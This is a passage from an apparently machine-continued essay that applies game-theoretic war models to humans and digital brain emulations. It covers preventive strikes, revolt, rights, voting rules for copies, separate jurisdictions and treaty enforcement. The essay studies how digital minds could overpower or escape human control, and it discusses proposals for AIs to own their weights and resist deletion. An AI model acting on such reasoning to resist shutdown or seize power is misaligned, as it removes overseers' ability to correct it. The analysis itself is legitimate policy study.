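- If humans fight now, they expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6.
- If they keep the peace, the most they can get now is the whole first prize, worth 1. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so they would then have to accept whatever emulations offered, even nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.

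So humans fight, even though both sides could do better under an agreement. Emulations expect 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 from a war now. If humans received 0.9 of the prize in each period, they would have 1.8 and emulations 0.2. But emulations would gain by breaking this agreement in the second period, and humans know that nobody could stop them then.

If humans would lose 1 from a war, fighting is worth only 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 to them, and they keep the peace as long as emulations concede enough of the first prize. That loss includes both the damage from the war and the gains from trade it would destroy. Humans with shares in a fast-growing emulation economy would lose a lot of money by wrecking it. Those without savings would lose much less, so they would have more reason to support an attack. Giving every human a stake in the emulations' firms would protect emulations as well as the poor.

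A trustworthy guarantee would also remove humans' reason to fight. Even if the loss from war were only 0.2, being sure of 0.6 in the second period would be enough. That is 60 per cent of the prize's value to them, which might take very little of the wealth. Under the earlier formula in which well-being levels off quickly, humans would get 60 per cent of the benefit of owning everything from 0.0025 per cent of it.

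When the two sides are nearly equal in power, each may also be tempted to strike first. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Promising to cooperate for as long as the other does wouldn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Suppose emulations would win with probability 0.7 if they struck first and 0.3 if humans did. Peace can then last without an outside enforcer only if the two sides' losses from the fighting itself add up to at least 0.4 of the value of what is at stake. The losses might be smaller than that. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a human population ruins a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds can capture the hardware intact. Humans might also lose little by switching emulations off. If they kept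 the files and restarted the emulations later, a strike would harm the emulations less, but humans would be more tempted to try it.

This logic is well supported as a motive for war but less so as a complete explanation. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks German fear of Russia's growth combined with other causes to make war more likely in 1914. The model also assumes that each side is a single decision-maker, but humans would be divided between those who profited from emulations and those who did not. A country without emulations might be more likely to bomb a rival's data centres than humanity as a whole would be to attack emulations, so emulations could be killed in a conflict between humans.

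Emulations would have more reason than humans to wait before fighting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that, in the models of Fearon and Powell (2006), a rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing. They also cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that fought anyway. An emulation would also have to survive to benefit from its side's rise. One that expects to be deleted tonight has no selfish reason to wait, so mistreatment could provoke a revolt that better-treated emulations would have postponed or never attempted.

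### The dilemma over rights

Humans could remove much of emulations' grievance by giving them rights while humans still had control. But a concession can make the other side stronger in later bargaining. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. Fearon says a main reason for the refusal was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Powell shows that the same basic mechanism underlies such disputes, preventive wars and first strikes. Giving votes to emulations, who can copy themselves, would be a concession of this kind, because the new voters would help decide every later question. If humans withhold all rights, however, abuse stays lawful and emulations have little to lose by revolting.

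Some rights would give emulations much less power than others, and a ban on torture would give them almost none. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that basic protections alone would keep the peace, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring them and because one side loses roughly as much from each protection as the other gains. They consider only human safety, so their doubt is not a reason to permit torture.

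They recommend rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument starts from a game in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Enforceable contracts would let them make a long series of mutually beneficial trades, which together can be worth more than the gains from attacking. Each side then does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to do so, and a law granting these rights would publicly signal that intention.

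Trade should protect biological humans best while they still own land, power stations and chip factories that emulations need. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile even with AIs that are better at every task, since an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on work a human could do. But competition from emulations may push wages for that work below what a human needs to live on. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade may stop protecting humans if AIs run short of something humans need to survive, such as energy. Late in the era, humans would therefore have to rely on their capital and on emulations' reluctance to undermine property law.

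*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing it needs to exist. It argues that such rights would also protect AIs from one another, so powerful AIs might stay loyal to a system of rights after they no longer feared humans. The equivalent for an emulation would be owning its own file and enough hardware to run it, and emulations would want that protection from one another even if no humans were left.

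Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs fully private. Uncontrolled copying could quickly upset the balance of power, and secrecy would make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. Denying an emulation privacy would be harsher than limiting its copying. A limit on copying would not affect its existing life, but an inspector who could read its state might be able to read its thoughts.

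Some experts worry that rights would prevent anyone from switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that human rights often conflict too, and that courts can resolve such conflicts by weighing the rights involved and following due process. A court could order an emulation paused instead of deleted. The suspect would experience no time in custody, but if the hearing took a month, friends running at about 1,000 times human speed would be 83 subjective years older when the suspect was restarted.

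### Votes for people who can copy themselves

Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about voting rights. They observe that US courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their property rights become worthless. But immigrants are usually a minority, whereas emulations could become a majority within one parliamentary term. If each of 1,000 emulations made one copy a month, and every copy did the same, they would outnumber 8 billion humans after 23 months.

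Suppose there are eventually 80 billion emulations, all copied from 1,000 people and running at 1,000 times human speed. The 8 billion humans' share of the vote would depend almost entirely on how the law counted copies.

| Voting rule | Humans' share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One vote for each running emulation | 9% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.01% |
| One vote for each original person, divided among the copies | 99.99999% |

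The essay *3. Uploading* proposes the last of these rules. An upload would inherit the vote of the person scanned and share it with any copies, so nobody could gain power by copying. The essay also proposes dividing human rights and moral worth this way, which is much harder to defend because a copy in pain does not suffer less when someone makes another copy. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, think the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if each had the same moral status as anyone else.

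Even if the rule applied only to votes, it would leave 80 billion people with almost no say in their laws. Humans could vote to take nearly everything the emulations earned. In a comment below *3. Uploading*, its author argues that a large oppressed class is too dangerous for technically advanced societies, because a few angry experts could do enormous damage. Another commenter replies that someone could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. That might work while humans controlled the machines, but if the two sides were nearly equal in power, trying to prevent a war this way could start one.

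One compromise would be two elected chambers, one for each side, that must both approve any law on property, taxes or copying. Neither side could then outvote the other, however many copies emulations made. Hanson expected "one man, one vote" to need substantial changes, and thought large families of copies would find obvious candidates to represent them, so emulations would have little difficulty filling their chamber. But once emulations were dominant, humans would keep their veto only if emulations chose to respect it.

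### One society or two

Hanson's preferred remedy is full integration under shared institutions. Lucius Caviola suggests separate jurisdictions, in which biological humans might govern the Earth and digital minds the rest of the accessible universe. Each could visit, work and do business in the other's territory, as foreigners do now, but could not vote there. He compares this to the United States respecting Canada's sovereignty even though it could invade.

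Separation would solve the voting problem, because copying emulations in space would not change an election on Earth. It would also give mistreated emulations somewhere to flee. But an escape would free only the copy that got away, because its owner would still have the file and could load another. Separation would also do little for the first emulations, who would depend on factories and power stations on Earth.

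The greatest weakness of giving emulations everything except the Earth is that it would shift the balance of power toward them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the solar system's resources lie beyond the Earth, and that a society with access to them could soon grow far larger than one without. They think a race to grow may be more likely than an immediate war, but that the winner could then easily coerce the loser. Under this plan, humans would concede that race at the start and then depend on the emulations to respect a border. Hanson's point that separated groups fight more often also counts against the plan, although Rwanda shows that integration does not guarantee peace.

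The two proposals could be combined. Emulations and humans could elect separate governments but share courts for contracts and property, so the same law would apply whether a human robbed an emulation or an emulation robbed a human. This would preserve much of the trade and mutual dependence that Hanson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on, without letting either side outvote the other.

Somebody would still have to enforce the agreement after emulations became stronger. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", artificial minds that both sides trust to carry out its terms. The two sides could build one together, but the less capable side might miss a hidden flaw. It could be safer for the less capable side to design the bot and the more capable side to inspect it. With plain emulations, the nearest equivalent would be a police force of copies of a person both sides trusted. Humans would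 have to help choose that person while they still had the power to refuse.

Emulations might agree to limit their own power for their own safety. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by giving up or limiting some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Emulations could accept a cap on copying or leave some power stations in human hands. Each concession would make humans less afraid of the future, but would leave emulations more exposed to the humans who distrusted them most.

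Hanson opposed delaying the technology to gain time for such arrangements. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so emulations would be cheaper and faster when they arrived, the transition would be more sudden, and the first few people copied would have a larger advantage. His argument does not apply to starting the legal work early. Before the first scan, there would be no emulations to experience ten years of debate as a longer period than humans do.
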